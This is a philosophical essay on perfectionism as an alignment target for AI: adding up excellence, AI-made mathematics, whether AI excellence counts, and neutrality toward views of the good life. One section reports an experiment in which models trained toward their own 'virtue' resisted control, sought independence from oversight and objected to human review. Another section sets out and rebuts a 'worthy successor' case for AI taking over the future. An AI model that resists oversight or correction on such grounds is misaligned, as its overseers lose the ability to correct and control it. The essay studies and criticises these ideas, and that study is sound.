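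Thresholds make morality less demanding, and Wall thinks they fit objective-goods perfectionism better than human-nature perfectionism. A successful life may need only enough friendship and knowledge, but someone with extraordinary gifts who stops at "enough" has hardly perfected her nature. Hurka objects that excellence calls for maximising. However, a threshold can limit the AI's help without limiting the prodigy's ambition, since the tutor can stop giving her priority at 40 while she aims for 100. The greater danger is that a threshold gives no protection to anything above it, as the table shows.

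One could also allow each person to favour her own perfection to a reasonable degree, and let her assistant do the same on her behalf. Wall warns that this permission seems to let people harm others to perfect themselves. An assistant helping a student win a scholarship might then try to discredit the other applicants, so the permission would need limits.

Rights can supply those limits, and perfectionism itself may justify them. Treating each other with respect is part of achieving goods such as friendship and community. Hurka also describes a view on which we have a duty to promote goods such as knowledge and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy them. Alternatively, rights may come from moral principles unrelated to excellence. That basis is safer for an AI, because it protects people even when the AI judges that they have little excellence to lose.

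The most defensible order for the tutor is probably to respect rights first, then help people below a modest threshold, and then use the plain sum to direct any remaining effort. Giving extra weight to the best adds little except an arbitrary exponent, and a designer can protect rare kinds of excellence separately. The hardest cases will involve help that people have come to rely on. If the school moves its only AI tutor from four struggling pupils to the prodigy, and the four get worse at mathematics over the following year, it is unclear whether the school has taken an ability from them or merely stopped providing a service. The move violates a right not to lose one's abilities only on the first description, so the designer has to decide when withdrawing help counts as harm.

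## Whose excellence counts: people, works or the AI itself

Besides a rule for adding up excellence, a designer needs to decide what to include in the total. Suppose the school's AI tutor could spend its nights proving theorems that no living mathematician could prove. If only people's excellence counts, the tutor should do this only when it helps somebody. A nonhumanistic perfectionist, who values great works for their own sake, would count the theorems. And if an AI can lead an excellent life, the designer may have to count that as well.

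These answers used to lead to much the same policy. Only people produced great science and art, so anyone who wanted more of either had to educate people and give them time to work. Once an AI can produce them too, the cheapest way to get more great science may be to stop educating people and buy more computers for the AI.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have already faced this choice. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions nobody has posted online. Four AI systems, using models that were public by late May, tried its second batch of ten problems. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the problems, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

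On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their subject. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics about a week earlier. In the declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the medallists accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which others then studied, simplified and eventually taught to students. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up, so a solution no longer shows that anyone has gained understanding.

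Tao arrives at a better goal by starting with the obvious one and repairing it:

1. Solve as many open problems as possible. This produces many wrong proofs.
2. Verify the solutions too. A computer can now check a proof that no human understands.
3. Explain them clearly as well. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ideas. Too much polish also does harm, because signs of an author's struggle show readers where to slow down.
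4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept the results.
5. Work the results into the definitive theory that the next generation learns.

A designer who cares only about works could stop at the second step. The later steps need people, and Tao considers the last one both the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up. An AI that proves a theorem every minute is therefore doing very well if only works count, even though it has barely begun to promote excellence in people.

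The Fields medallists describe what mathematics is for, which doesn't commit them to a view about what makes a life good. Some mathematicians also disagree with them about the goal. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from people who mainly want to solve problems to people who mainly want to understand, and he doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. They disagree about which human excellence matters, which gives an AI no reason to take over the solving, and if it did, the problem-solvers would if anything lose more than the people who mainly want to understand.

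Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, comes closer to nonhumanistic perfectionism in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood, and he thinks anyone who believes in mathematical truths independent of us should welcome an AI that finds more of them. But he adds that these are truths "that we find useful", which ties their value back to people.

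Independent truths also support the nonhumanistic view less than they seem to. If a theorem was true before anyone proved it, an AI that proves it adds no truth to the world. It adds a proof, and if nobody ever reads the proof, it is hard to say what has improved. A cantata did not exist until someone composed it, so nonhumanistic perfectionists can argue more easily from art than from mathematics, unless they treat proofs as works of art too. They could support that by citing Tao, who lists enduring works of aesthetic value among the goals of mathematics.

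A different defence of AI results appeals to their benefits. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects AI to benefit economics enormously even if fewer economists know its central insights. A perfectionist who values only people's excellence can accept this and still count it as a loss that fewer economists know those insights.

In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, M. Levent Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become very good at proving theorems without getting better at the rest of mathematics. If an AI came to understand and explain mathematics better than anyone, the medallists would have to hold that it matters for *people* to understand it. At least one of them does hold this. Universiteit Leiden (2026) quotes Peter Scholze as saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

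### A result and the achievement of finding it

When Gowers was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that two positive cubes never add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers. He looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n*!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. He never proved the theorem, but when he later studied difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself.

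A proof from an AI would have given him the theorem without any of this. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) makes the same point about the whole field, that AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to our collective understanding. An alignment target should therefore treat the result, people's understanding of it and the achievement of finding it as separate goods.

| What happens | Result | People's understanding | People's achievement |
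|---|---|---|---|
| An AI proves a theorem and nobody can follow the proof | Yes | None | None |
| An AI proves it and mathematicians turn the proof into a textbook chapter | Yes | Yes | The explanation, though not the discovery |
| A mathematician proves it after ten years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A boy fails to prove it but discovers difference sequences | No | Yes, of something else | Some |

How much each good matters depends on the result. Nobody should hold an AI back from finding a vaccine so that a researcher can make the discovery, because patients need the vaccine. But if a theorem has no known use, people may gain more from looking for a proof than from having one. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that AI is using up good open problems as if they were a non-renewable resource. Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to solve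 it first, which gives researchers a reason not to share promising ideas.

The loss is limited, since a student can still work out for herself a proof that an AI found last year. But she can't be the first to find it, and her supervisor can't use the problem to test whether she has a new idea. An AI that cared about people's excellence would therefore have some reason to leave certain problems alone, or to offer a mathematician a hint instead of a proof. An AI that cared only about works would have no such reason unless people could produce work that it could not.

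Publications are a poor measure of people's excellence when AI may have done much of the work. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports an emerging view among journal editors that they should judge the mathematics itself, however much of it came from AI. He agrees, but points out that hiring and prize committees have long used publications as a proxy for a mathematician's ability. A developer who used the same proxy could report a large rise in human excellence even if AI had produced all the proofs.

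### Neanderthals and machines

A designer who wants an AI to count only people's excellence needs a reason for leaving everyone else out. One possible reason is membership of the human species, which Dorsey tests by imagining that Neanderthals had survived. They can't have children with humans, but they live in the same societies, form lasting friendships with humans, and match them in intellect and language. Human-nature perfectionism implies that a Neanderthal's good lies in developing Neanderthal nature, while her human neighbour's lies in developing human nature. Dorsey finds it absurd that two such similar people should have fundamentally different goods. If species could make that difference, he asks, why couldn't belonging to a nomadic rather than a settled people?

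A defender can reply that the two natures overlap so much that both women should live in nearly the same way. But then it is mostly the shared capacities that explain how they should live, and being human adds little. If so, it seems that the excellence of an AI with the same capacities could count too.

The story suggests that a being needn't be human for excellence to improve its life. It doesn't show that intellect and language are sufficient, because we naturally assume that the Neanderthals also feel pain, grow up and care about their friends, as humans do. An AI might have intellect and language without anything being good or bad for it. Its proofs could then be great works, but they wouldn't benefit it.

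Perfectionists who grant that an AI has a good of its own face another difficulty, because developers largely choose what an AI is like. Perfectionists can say that a cat flourishes by living well as a cat, since nobody chose what cats are like. But if developers trained an AI to devote itself to sorting invoices, flourishing as that kind of AI might mean sorting invoices, so they could not work out from its nature what they should have trained it to do.

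### Whether a more capable AI would matter more

If an AI's excellence counts, it might come to count for more than ours:

1. The excellence in a life is what gives it value.
2. An AI could reach far greater excellence than any human.
3. Its existence would therefore have more value than a human life.
4. Where AI and humans compete for energy, land or control of the future, the AI should win.

The writer Daniel Faggella defends a conclusion of this kind. He wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would want it to determine the future in our place.

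Even among humans, it is doubtful that greater excellence gives someone a stronger claim. The prodigy's mathematics may be three times as good as a classmate's, but that doesn't give her three times the claim to be rescued from a fire. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) offer one explanation, based on Rawls's view that being a full and equal member of society requires the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that an AI could have both capacities without being able to feel anything, and that it would then share our moral status. An even more capable AI would pass the same threshold without gaining a higher status.

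Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems have these capacities, or that future ones will acquire them unless someone designs them to. They also reject simply giving artificial persons the same rights as humans, because the two would differ in what makes them the same individual over time and in what they need to continue existing. They answer the claim that an AI could outrank us, but equal status protects people less well from being neglected than from being replaced. Someone could grant everyone equal status and still direct most computing power to the AI's own research because more excellence would come of it.

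Another reply is that capability is only part of excellence. Aristotle's list of excellences includes justice, so an AI that took land from the people living on it would be too unjust to deserve the land. Hurka's 1993 list would not support this reply.

If a designer adds up excellence and counts each copy of an AI as a separate individual, a company could make humanity's share of the total negligible by renting servers to run more copies, even if no copy surpassed an ordinary person. This result is better taken as a reason to doubt that copies add up in this way, though some would accept it.

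The reply that needs the fewest philosophical assumptions is that whoever hands over control could be wrong about whether the successor is worthy. They have to judge this beforehand, probably from the AI's performance on tests. If they are wrong, for instance because the AI can't experience anything, they may have no way to take control back. So even a person who accepts all four steps has reason to wait.

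### Training an AI to pursue its own excellence

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested how models behave when their training tells them to pursue their own excellence. They used constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites draft answers to fit a written set of principles, and then trained other models, or the same one, on the rewritten answers. They compared three constitutions, each with ten articles:

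- **Virtuous**, based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*: the AI should evaluate every instruction instead of simply obeying, resist being shaped by rewards or approval, and regard excellent "rational assistance" as its own ultimate good.
- **Subordinate**, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave" in the *Politics*: the AI should take its goals from humans and regard its dependence on them as good for it.
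- **Generic**, based on Anthropic's early work: the AI should be helpful and harmless.

They trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and then of the larger Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large. They measured misuse with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. To measure the danger of losing control of an AI, they asked each model whether it would say each of 779 statements, in 13 categories such as acquiring power, escaping human oversight and becoming more intelligent. Other AI models judged the answers.

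They also tested behaviour in 50 workplace scenarios, where an AI playing a colleague or manager spent up to ten turns pressing the model to give up something, such as authority or access. A judge model scored the model's resistance from 1 to 10. In a separate test, the model learned of a decision affecting it or its work, and the judge recorded whether the model acted against that decision.

The table gives their main rates. In every row, a higher rate means more risk. "Direct training" means some training examples were rewritten answers to statements like those in the test. The Qwen models with a constitution also had this training.

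| Test | Virtuous | Subordinate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: risky answers to the statements | 48.8% | 21.8% | 44.2% (generic) |
| The same, with direct training | 53.5% | 15.4% | 37.1% (generic) |
| Mistral-7B: harmful answers on HarmBench | 2.5% | 18.8% | 10.8% (generic) |
| The same, with direct training | 9.6% | 22.5% | 15.8% (generic) |
| Qwen3.5: risky answers to the statements | 49.7% | 29.1% | 49.8% (no constitution) |
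| Qwen3.5: harmful answers on HarmBench | 9.3% | 15.4% | 11.1% (no constitution) |
| Qwen3.5: resistance in conversation, 1 to 10 | 5.95 | 3.85 | 4.83 (no constitution) |

The virtuous models were harder to misuse than the subordinate ones, but they were also harder to control and acted against decisions significantly more often. Del Pinal and colleagues trace both results to the same disposition, arguing that a model that obeys people against its own judgement will also obey people with bad aims.

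They also further trained a single generic model, which initially gave risky answers to 32.3% of the statements. After a thousand more examples, half of them fitted to the virtuous constitution, the rate rose to 52.9%. It fell to 14.6% with subordinate examples and rose to 36.6% with additional generic examples. The subordinate examples also raised the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 3.8% to 21.7%. Part of this pattern depends on the judge, however. When the judge recorded only whether an answer agreed with the statement, the rate started at 45.8% and reached 54.8% with virtuous examples and 51.1% with generic ones, and those two trends did not differ significantly.

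On Qwen3.5, the virtuous model gave risky answers no more often than the model with no constitution, so the gap in that row exists because subordination lowered the rate. The conversations are better evidence that virtue training has an effect of its own, because there the virtuous model resisted significantly more than the model with no constitution.

It is less clear whether the virtuous models leaned more toward independence or power. Among the directly trained Mistral models, the virtuous one gave risky answers to 65.0% of the statements about independence from human oversight, against 1.7% for the subordinate one. For acquiring power, the rates were 28.3% and 10.0%. On Qwen3.5, the rates for power were closer, at 28.3% and 23.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. But the Qwen conversations showed the reverse pattern, with a clear gap on keeping power (5.50 against 3.50) and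 an uncertain one on accepting oversight (6.60 against 5.65).

The scores also count some conduct that few people would call dangerous. An answer that expresses a wish to be more creative counts as "risky", though creativity is an ordinary perfectionist aim. The resistance score doesn't depend on whether the model had good reason to resist, and in the test about decisions, politely asking for a decision to be reconsidered counts as acting against it.

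One could object that the virtuous constitution builds in the result, since it includes instructions to choose deliberately instead of obeying and to refuse its own degradation. Del Pinal and colleagues partly answer this by testing a minimal version that contains little more than "Be virtuous". Qwen3.5 trained on the minimal version gave risky answers to 47.4% of the statements, close to the 49.7% with the full constitution. But both figures are close to the rate with no constitution, and they didn't test the minimal version in the conversations, where virtue training made a difference. The wording clearly mattered in some categories. On statements about deferring to authorities, the model gave risky answers to 43.3% with the full constitution and 18.3% with the minimal one.

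These models are all far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which may generalise differently from the same training. None of the constitutions combined virtue with a willingness to accept correction, although modesty about one's own judgement is arguably a virtue in an assistant that millions of people rely on. The experiment supports a warning against telling an AI only to pursue its own excellence, but it doesn't show that every virtuous AI would resist control.

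### Excellence as a way of acting

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, Grietzer rejects the assumption that excellence is a quantity for an AI to maximise. He argues that rational people act within practices such as mathematics, art and friendship, and that they "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness kindly. A practice has standards for scoring actions, and high-scoring actions tend to lead to more high-scoring actions. Someone who reasons this way still wants high scores overall, but only through actions that themselves score highly.

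Grietzer illustrates this with an older essay in which Tao describes good mathematics as part of a larger story that generates more good mathematics. When an elegant proof leads to clearer definitions and new theorems, Grietzer takes this as confirmation that mathematicians are right to care about elegance, whereas a maximiser may conclude that elegance was only a means to those results.

The safety argument follows from the restriction on means. An AI that maximises the number of theorems might seize the world's computers. On Grietzer's account, an AI mathematician would have no reason to do this, because seizing computers isn't good mathematics. He thinks a practice like mathematical research plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude such moves, but he calls the issue "nuanced".

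The boundary of a practice is hard to draw because mathematicians also have to do things that aren't mathematics, such as applying for grants and arguing for computer time. If the boundary excluded all this, the practice would run out of resources, and if it admitted whatever helps mathematics, it would again include the computers. Grietzer proposes pairing each practice with a support practice that has its own standards for obtaining resources. A good couples' therapist, for instance, supports a relationship without being part of it. He concedes that an AI devoted to supporting one practice might still harm other people and practices.

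The Virtuous constitution comes fairly close to Grietzer's idea, since it locates the AI's good in assisting excellently. In one transcript that Del Pinal and colleagues publish, the model objects to human review of its decisions because the review would slow its work without making it more accurate. An AI that cares about doing its job well can therefore find reasons within the job to resist oversight, and the boundaries of the practice don't prevent this. The transcript is only a rough test of Grietzer's view, because he would also make corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, a virtue that applies everywhere. If that worked, corrigibility would set the limit, rather than the boundaries of the practice.

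Natural boundaries also give little protection to people whom an AI outperforms. Grietzer's standard does count against companies that rush out proofs without explaining them or crediting earlier work, because that isn't a mathematical way to promote mathematics. But AI mathematicians that wrote beautifully, cited everyone and inspired each other to further discoveries would be promoting mathematics mathematically, and human mathematicians might still have nothing left to do. To rule this out, a designer has to add to the standard that mathematics is a practice *for people*.

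### Promoting people's excellence or its own

Suppose the school wants to replace its tutor with a better one. A tutor that pursues its own excellence as a teacher has a reason to object, because it would no longer teach. A tutor that aims only at the pupils' excellence has a reason to help with the handover if it agrees that the new tutor is better. If it disagrees, it has a reason to resist for the pupils' sake, and it might resist as stubbornly as the first.

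A designer can therefore learn only a limited amount about one kind of tutor from evidence about the other. In the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues, the virtuous models learned to evaluate instructions before following them. That finding is the most likely to carry over, because any AI that decides what is good for people has to do some of that. Any resistance that comes from the articles on the AI's self-respect need not carry over, since a target that names only the pupils contains nothing like them. In the other direction, proof that a tutor makes its pupils better at mathematics would not show that the tutor will let the school switch it off.

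A designer could measure the difference by repeating the experiment with two new constitutions. The first would give the AI the sole aim of developing people's abilities, and the second would add that the people responsible for the AI may correct or replace it. If models trained on the first resisted as much as the virtuous ones did, the cause would probably be the AI's confidence in its own judgement of what is good, regardless of who benefits. If the added clause removed the resistance and HarmBench scores stayed low, a perfectionist designer could avoid the trade-off between misuse and control that Del Pinal and colleagues found.

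## Whether an AI may favour a disputed view of the good life

An AI tutor that serves only its pupils still acts on somebody's view of what is good for them, and other people may reasonably reject that view. Defenders of neutrality say a state may not favour such a view, so a designer needs to know whether their arguments are sound and whether they apply to an AI company.

Suppose a warehouse worker asks his AI assistant every Friday for the best odds on the weekend's football. He can afford his bets and enjoys working them out. The company that built the assistant wants it to encourage study over gambling, so the assistant gives him the odds and adds that a local college still has places on an evening course in statistics.

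### What neutrality would require

Neutrality can't sensibly mean having equal effects on every way of life. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, notes that nearly all philosophers in this debate reject that version, because any law or policy helps some ways of life more than others. An assistant, for example, makes betting easier if it quickly finds odds and harder if it refuses. According to Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, developers who pursued equal effects anyway could train a model until talking to it no longer changed how people meant to vote. But the model would do this by keeping people from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding good arguments or lying.

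Philosophers therefore usually apply neutrality to an authority's aims or to its justifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four formulations, which the table applies to the assistant.

| Formulation | When the assistant may encourage study over betting | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: do not promote the good unless the people under your authority agree to it | If the worker has agreed, for instance by switching on a setting | He may have "agreed" by accepting terms he never read |
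| Consensus: do not aim to promote the good unless society agrees about it | If nearly everyone thinks study is better, though they may agree only that compulsive gambling is bad | A state could promote a religion that nearly everyone shares |
| Justification: do not justify your acts by views of the good that are open to reasonable disagreement | If the company's reason is, say, to prevent debt | A state could promote a religion on the grounds that it keeps the peace |
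| Justification and aims: as above, and do not pursue neutral ends by favouring some permissible views of the good | Hardly ever, though it may warn him about debt | Outsiders can't easily check what a company is aiming at |

The company could satisfy the third formulation if the worker's gambling were putting him in debt, but he can afford his bets. The remaining reason to steer him towards the course is that study is a better way to spend an evening, and a neutral authority may not rely on that reason.

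Schefczyk (2012), in *Neutralism, perfectionism and respect for persons*, defends a more permissive neutrality. He distinguishes agreement on a policy from agreement on the reasons for it. Hurka supports compulsory schooling because he thinks knowledge is good in itself, while Mill's reason was that educated people have access to higher pleasures. Schefczyk lets officials act on disputed reasons like these as long as people agree that the policy is reasonable. By this standard, the company could encourage study for perfectionist reasons if its users agreed, whatever their reasons, that an assistant should do so. A survey could establish whether users agree more easily than an investigation could establish the company's motives.

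### Respecting a person and respecting his views

The main argument for neutrality appeals to respect. The philosopher Charles Larmore reasons roughly as follows:

1. What is distinctive about persons is that they can think and act on the basis of reasons.
2. To respect someone is to engage that ability, so political principles should be as justifiable to him as they are to us.
3. People who disagree about the good can justify principles to each other only if they set their disputed views aside and argue from common ground.

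The argument's weak point is that it does not separate a person's reasoning from his conclusions. Raz objects that people can revise their views of the good in response to evidence and argument. If study is better than betting, an authority that tells the worker why treats him as someone who can follow reasons, even though it rejects his present view. On this view of respect, openly recommending study is better than quietly moving the betting odds to the bottom of the screen, because only the recommendation gives him something to assess.

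Martha Nussbaum replies that people's doctrines are so deeply part of their search for meaning that a government that denigrates the doctrines suggests the people who hold them are worth less. Her reply is strongest for commitments that are central to someone's identity. A devout Muslim's faith is probably like that, and a professional poker player's game may be, but a few bets on a Friday probably aren't. An assistant that has seen only a request for odds can't tell whether gambling is that important to the user.

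The scope of this protection also depends on how reasonable a view must be to deserve it. If its holder must keep testing it against new evidence, many common views fail, and an authority may disfavour them. Nussbaum sets a much lower standard, which protects any view a person reaches while trying to find meaning in life, including astrology. Neutrality then covers a very broad range of views, but it no longer fits the idea that we respect people for their ability to respond to reasons.

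Jonathan Quong has an argument that doesn't depend on anybody's identity. As he told Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, a person acts paternalistically when he tries to benefit someone partly because he doubts that she would decide well if left to herself. Quong considers this presumptively wrong towards competent adults, even without coercion. He asks perfectionists why people with a fair share of rights and resources wouldn't find worthwhile activities for themselves. The assistant can answer without paternalism that the worker may not have known about the course, but that wouldn't explain mentioning it a tenth time. Perfectionists also reply that it isn't insulting to assume people sometimes make mistakes. A state assumes that people make mistakes about justice whenever it enforces a law that some citizens think unjust.

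Schefczyk avoids the weak point in Larmore's argument by protecting the decision instead of the view behind it. He imagines a man of modest talent who gives up a promising marriage for an unpromising career. The marriage would be better for him, but he has decent reasons for his choice and the right to decide which of his reasons to act on. A friend may argue with him, but he decides when he has heard enough. Schefczyk makes an exception for activities that virtually nobody thinks add value to a life, such as smoking, because people who engage in them probably aren't responding to their own reasons. The exception doesn't cover betting on football, since plenty of people value the excitement and the calculation. The assistant may therefore recommend the course, but it should stop if the worker tells it to.

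### Self-respect, and whether it has to be merited

Rawls also argues from self-respect, which he thinks consists of a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out and confidence in one's ability to carry it out. If an authority announces that some pursuits are better than others, people devoted to those ranked lower may lose that conviction.

Steven Wall answers that *merited* self-respect is what matters. People want worthwhile lives, and a false but secure belief that they have them is a poor substitute. AI makes this reply more convincing, because a flattering assistant could easily give everyone that belief. But the reply helps the perfectionist only if the assistant judges merit correctly. If the worker has spent years building a careful statistical model of the football league, an assistant that treats his bets as a lapse undermines self-respect he has earned.

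Perfectionists can also reply, following Matthew Kramer, that people can take pride in their society's achievements even if they don't take part in them. This may justify paying for an orchestra, but a private remark about an evening course gives nobody else anything to be proud of.

### Why bar the good but not justice?

People disagree about justice as well as about the good. A company that won't let its assistant rank study above betting will still want it to sort job applications fairly, and people dispute what fairness requires. Critics of neutrality ask why an authority may act on disputed views about justice but not on disputed views about the good. Philosophers call this the asymmetry objection.

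Quong answers by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement, which *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (Fowler and Stemplowska, 2014) explains using his examples. Mike thinks recreational drug use is wrong because God forbids it. Sara is an atheist who thinks morality concerns only how we treat each other. They share no standard for settling the matter, so their disagreement is "foundational". Sara also disagrees with Tony about whether a government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. She gives more weight to equality of opportunity and he gives more to religious freedom, but each recognises the other's reason as a good one, so their disagreement is "justificatory". If Sara loses a fair vote to Tony, she can still accept the result as based on values she shares.

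Quong defines reasonable people as those who accept society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. So their disagreements about justice are always justificatory, while those about the good are usually foundational.

Fowler and Stemplowska ask how much people must share for a disagreement to count as justificatory. If they must accept every value the other side relies on, many ordinary disputes about justice don't qualify. For example, Alice may think privacy at work is valuable in itself while Rob denies it. But if sharing freedom, equality and fairness is enough, people who disagree about the good can share those values too, and could likewise agree to settle the rest by a vote. Either way, Quong no longer has a reason to treat disputes about justice differently from disputes about the good.

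McDevitt (2016), in *An Argument for Anti-Perfectionism*, also opposes perfectionism, but thinks Quong succeeds only by idealising citizens. He proposes treating justice as a set of constraints that people could all agree to, whereas judgements about the good depend on metaphysical beliefs that they could not all share. This suits an AI fairly well, because constraints limit what it does to people and leave them to choose their own aims. But what some constraints require depends on a view of the good. For example, an assistant that must not harm the worker has to decide whether losing forty pounds he can spare is a harm.

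Simon Clarke argues that a neutral state is safer than a perfectionist one, even if the state would never be mistaken about the good, because we don't know what the true account of the good would require. If God exists and demands a certain kind of worship, a perfectionist state might have to force people to attend. A neutral state can also be oppressive, but it has fewer reasons to be. This is a serious argument against giving a powerful AI excellence as its only aim, because such an AI would do whatever its theory of the good required. It is a much weaker argument against letting an AI make a remark about an evening course. Clarke also considers a state that is neutral about basic rights and perfectionist about lesser matters, and a designer could similarly let an AI make suggestions as long as it respected people's rights.

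### Perfectionism without a whole doctrine

Some recent perfectionists accept that reasonable people disagree deeply about the good and try to work within that disagreement. Joseph Chan's moderate perfectionism lets officials appeal to particular judgements about good lives, but not to any complete moral or religious system. Mang defends this approach in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*. His examples include the judgements that close relationships, aesthetic experience and courage contribute to a good life, and that addiction to hard drugs is seriously harmful. A judgement must be sound as well as widely accepted, so a popular racist belief would not qualify.

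An AI could judge that understanding contributes to a good life, or that compulsive gambling is harmful, without first settling what human nature is. But these judgements don't imply that a particular man should study on Friday night. Under moderate perfectionism, an assistant can offer goods and warn about harms, but it can rank few harmless activities above others.

What counts as neutral also depends on whose agreement is required. Chan wants states to be able to promote Confucian values such as filial piety, if they give reasons that don't presuppose Confucianism. Mang doubts that anyone who rejects Confucianism has reason to accept filial piety in the Confucian sense, rather than respect and care in general. Suppose a woman in Taipei asks an assistant whether to turn down a job abroad so that she can live with her elderly father. If the assistant may rely only on what people in Taipei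 and San Francisco both accept, it can mention the value of close relationships but not a daughter's special duty. Her neighbours might consider that answer far from neutral.

Collis Tahzib goes further and argues that states must promote good lives. *A perfectionist original position?* (Laborde, 2024) explains how Tahzib adapts Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own talents or tastes. Tahzib's choosers also want to flourish, and they know that some ways of life involve more flourishing than others. He thinks they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and then let the state give up some further economic equality to promote flourishing.

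Laborde doubts that the liberties are secure, because people who fear ending up in a worthless life might want the state to restrict a cult that preaches blind obedience and suicide, even if its members join freely. She also compares the agreement to a blank cheque, because the choosers accept it before anyone has specified what flourishing is.

Tahzib counts people as reasonable only if they accept the value of moral, intellectual and artistic excellence, so a state can dismiss the objections of anyone who doesn't. Mang objects that this definition risks assuming the conclusion. A company that defined a reasonable user as one who values study could likewise dismiss the warehouse worker's complaint without answering it.

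### From states to AI developers

Unlike a state, an AI company can't imprison people or tax them to pay for things they dislike, and its users can switch to another assistant. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, nevertheless hold that the abstract principles about whether neutrality is possible and desirable apply to private developers too. They also give reasons against requiring neutrality. People may prefer a model with opinions, and American companies have a constitutional right to free speech, which may cover how they moderate content. That right limits what a government may demand of a developer, but doesn't determine what the developer ought to do.

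Some arguments for neutrality apply to an AI better than others. Larmore's argument concerns coercive or political principles, and an AI's suggestion is neither. Nussbaum and Rawls worry about an authority that publicly ranks citizens' lives. People needn't take a company's opinion as their society's verdict on them, though they might if a school or a benefits office adopted the assistant. Quong's argument applies best, since paternalism in his sense doesn't require coercion.

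Quong also questions Raz's account of authority, on which someone has authority over you if you would act better on your own reasons by following her directives than by using your own judgement. Quong imagines an aunt who rightly thinks you should stop watching repeats of a sitcom and learn chess. He argues that she has no authority over how you spend your evenings, even if you would live better by obeying her, so he restricts Raz's test to duties of justice. Raz replies that people often have reason to make personal decisions for themselves. If that reply fails and the test is not restricted, a sufficiently wise AI would acquire authority over much of people's private lives. Even without such authority, the aunt or an AI assistant may still recommend chess.

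But an aunt has only a few nephews and nieces, while more than a billion people use AI, and most of them use models built by a few companies. Stray reports an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations about politics with several models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The shift was as large as two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. The experiment measured voting intentions after a conversation, which may be easier to change than a person's idea of a good life. Even so, a slight preference for study, repeated in everyone's conversations, could change how a society spends its free time before anyone noticed.

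The freedom to leave protects people only if they notice the influence and have a better alternative. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that many AI companies present their models as neutral or say they are working towards neutrality, yet some models play down their makers' controversies. A user is unlikely to discover this from a single answer. According to Fisher and colleagues, a model can still influence people who know it is biased. Developers are also worse placed than states in one respect, because users cannot vote them out as citizens can a government.

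*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) accepts that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, but considers it an essential public good to have several pluralistic systems that people on all sides widely use and trust. This suggests that the duty to be neutral grows with a system's reach and with how hard it is to avoid. A monastery could openly build an assistant that prefers contemplation to football, but the assistant that comes with most people's phones should be much more reluctant to rank the ways they might spend an evening.

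### How close to neutral an AI can get

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. Any idea of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderation is also a political position, and doing nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully establish an authority's intentions or predict all the consequences of its acts. AI adds technical obstacles, because training data and human raters have biases and a model that is neutral on average can still give slanted answers.

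They follow Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it, which they developed for political questions. The table shows what each might involve if the worker asked whether betting is a waste of his time.

| Level | Technique | What would happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | It frustrates him and may withhold something useful |
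| Single answer | Avoidance | It explains how bookmakers set odds | He may be confused, and the choice of facts can suggest a view |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | The answer is long, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable |
| Single answer | Output transparency | It gives an opinion and labels it as biased | The opinion can still influence him |
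| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | It treats gamblers and students alike | It ignores his circumstances |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the view he already holds | It may reinforce his biases |
| Whole system | System transparency | The company publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All AI systems | Neutrality through diversity | Other assistants offer other views | He may face contradictory answers, and some systems may be unsafe |

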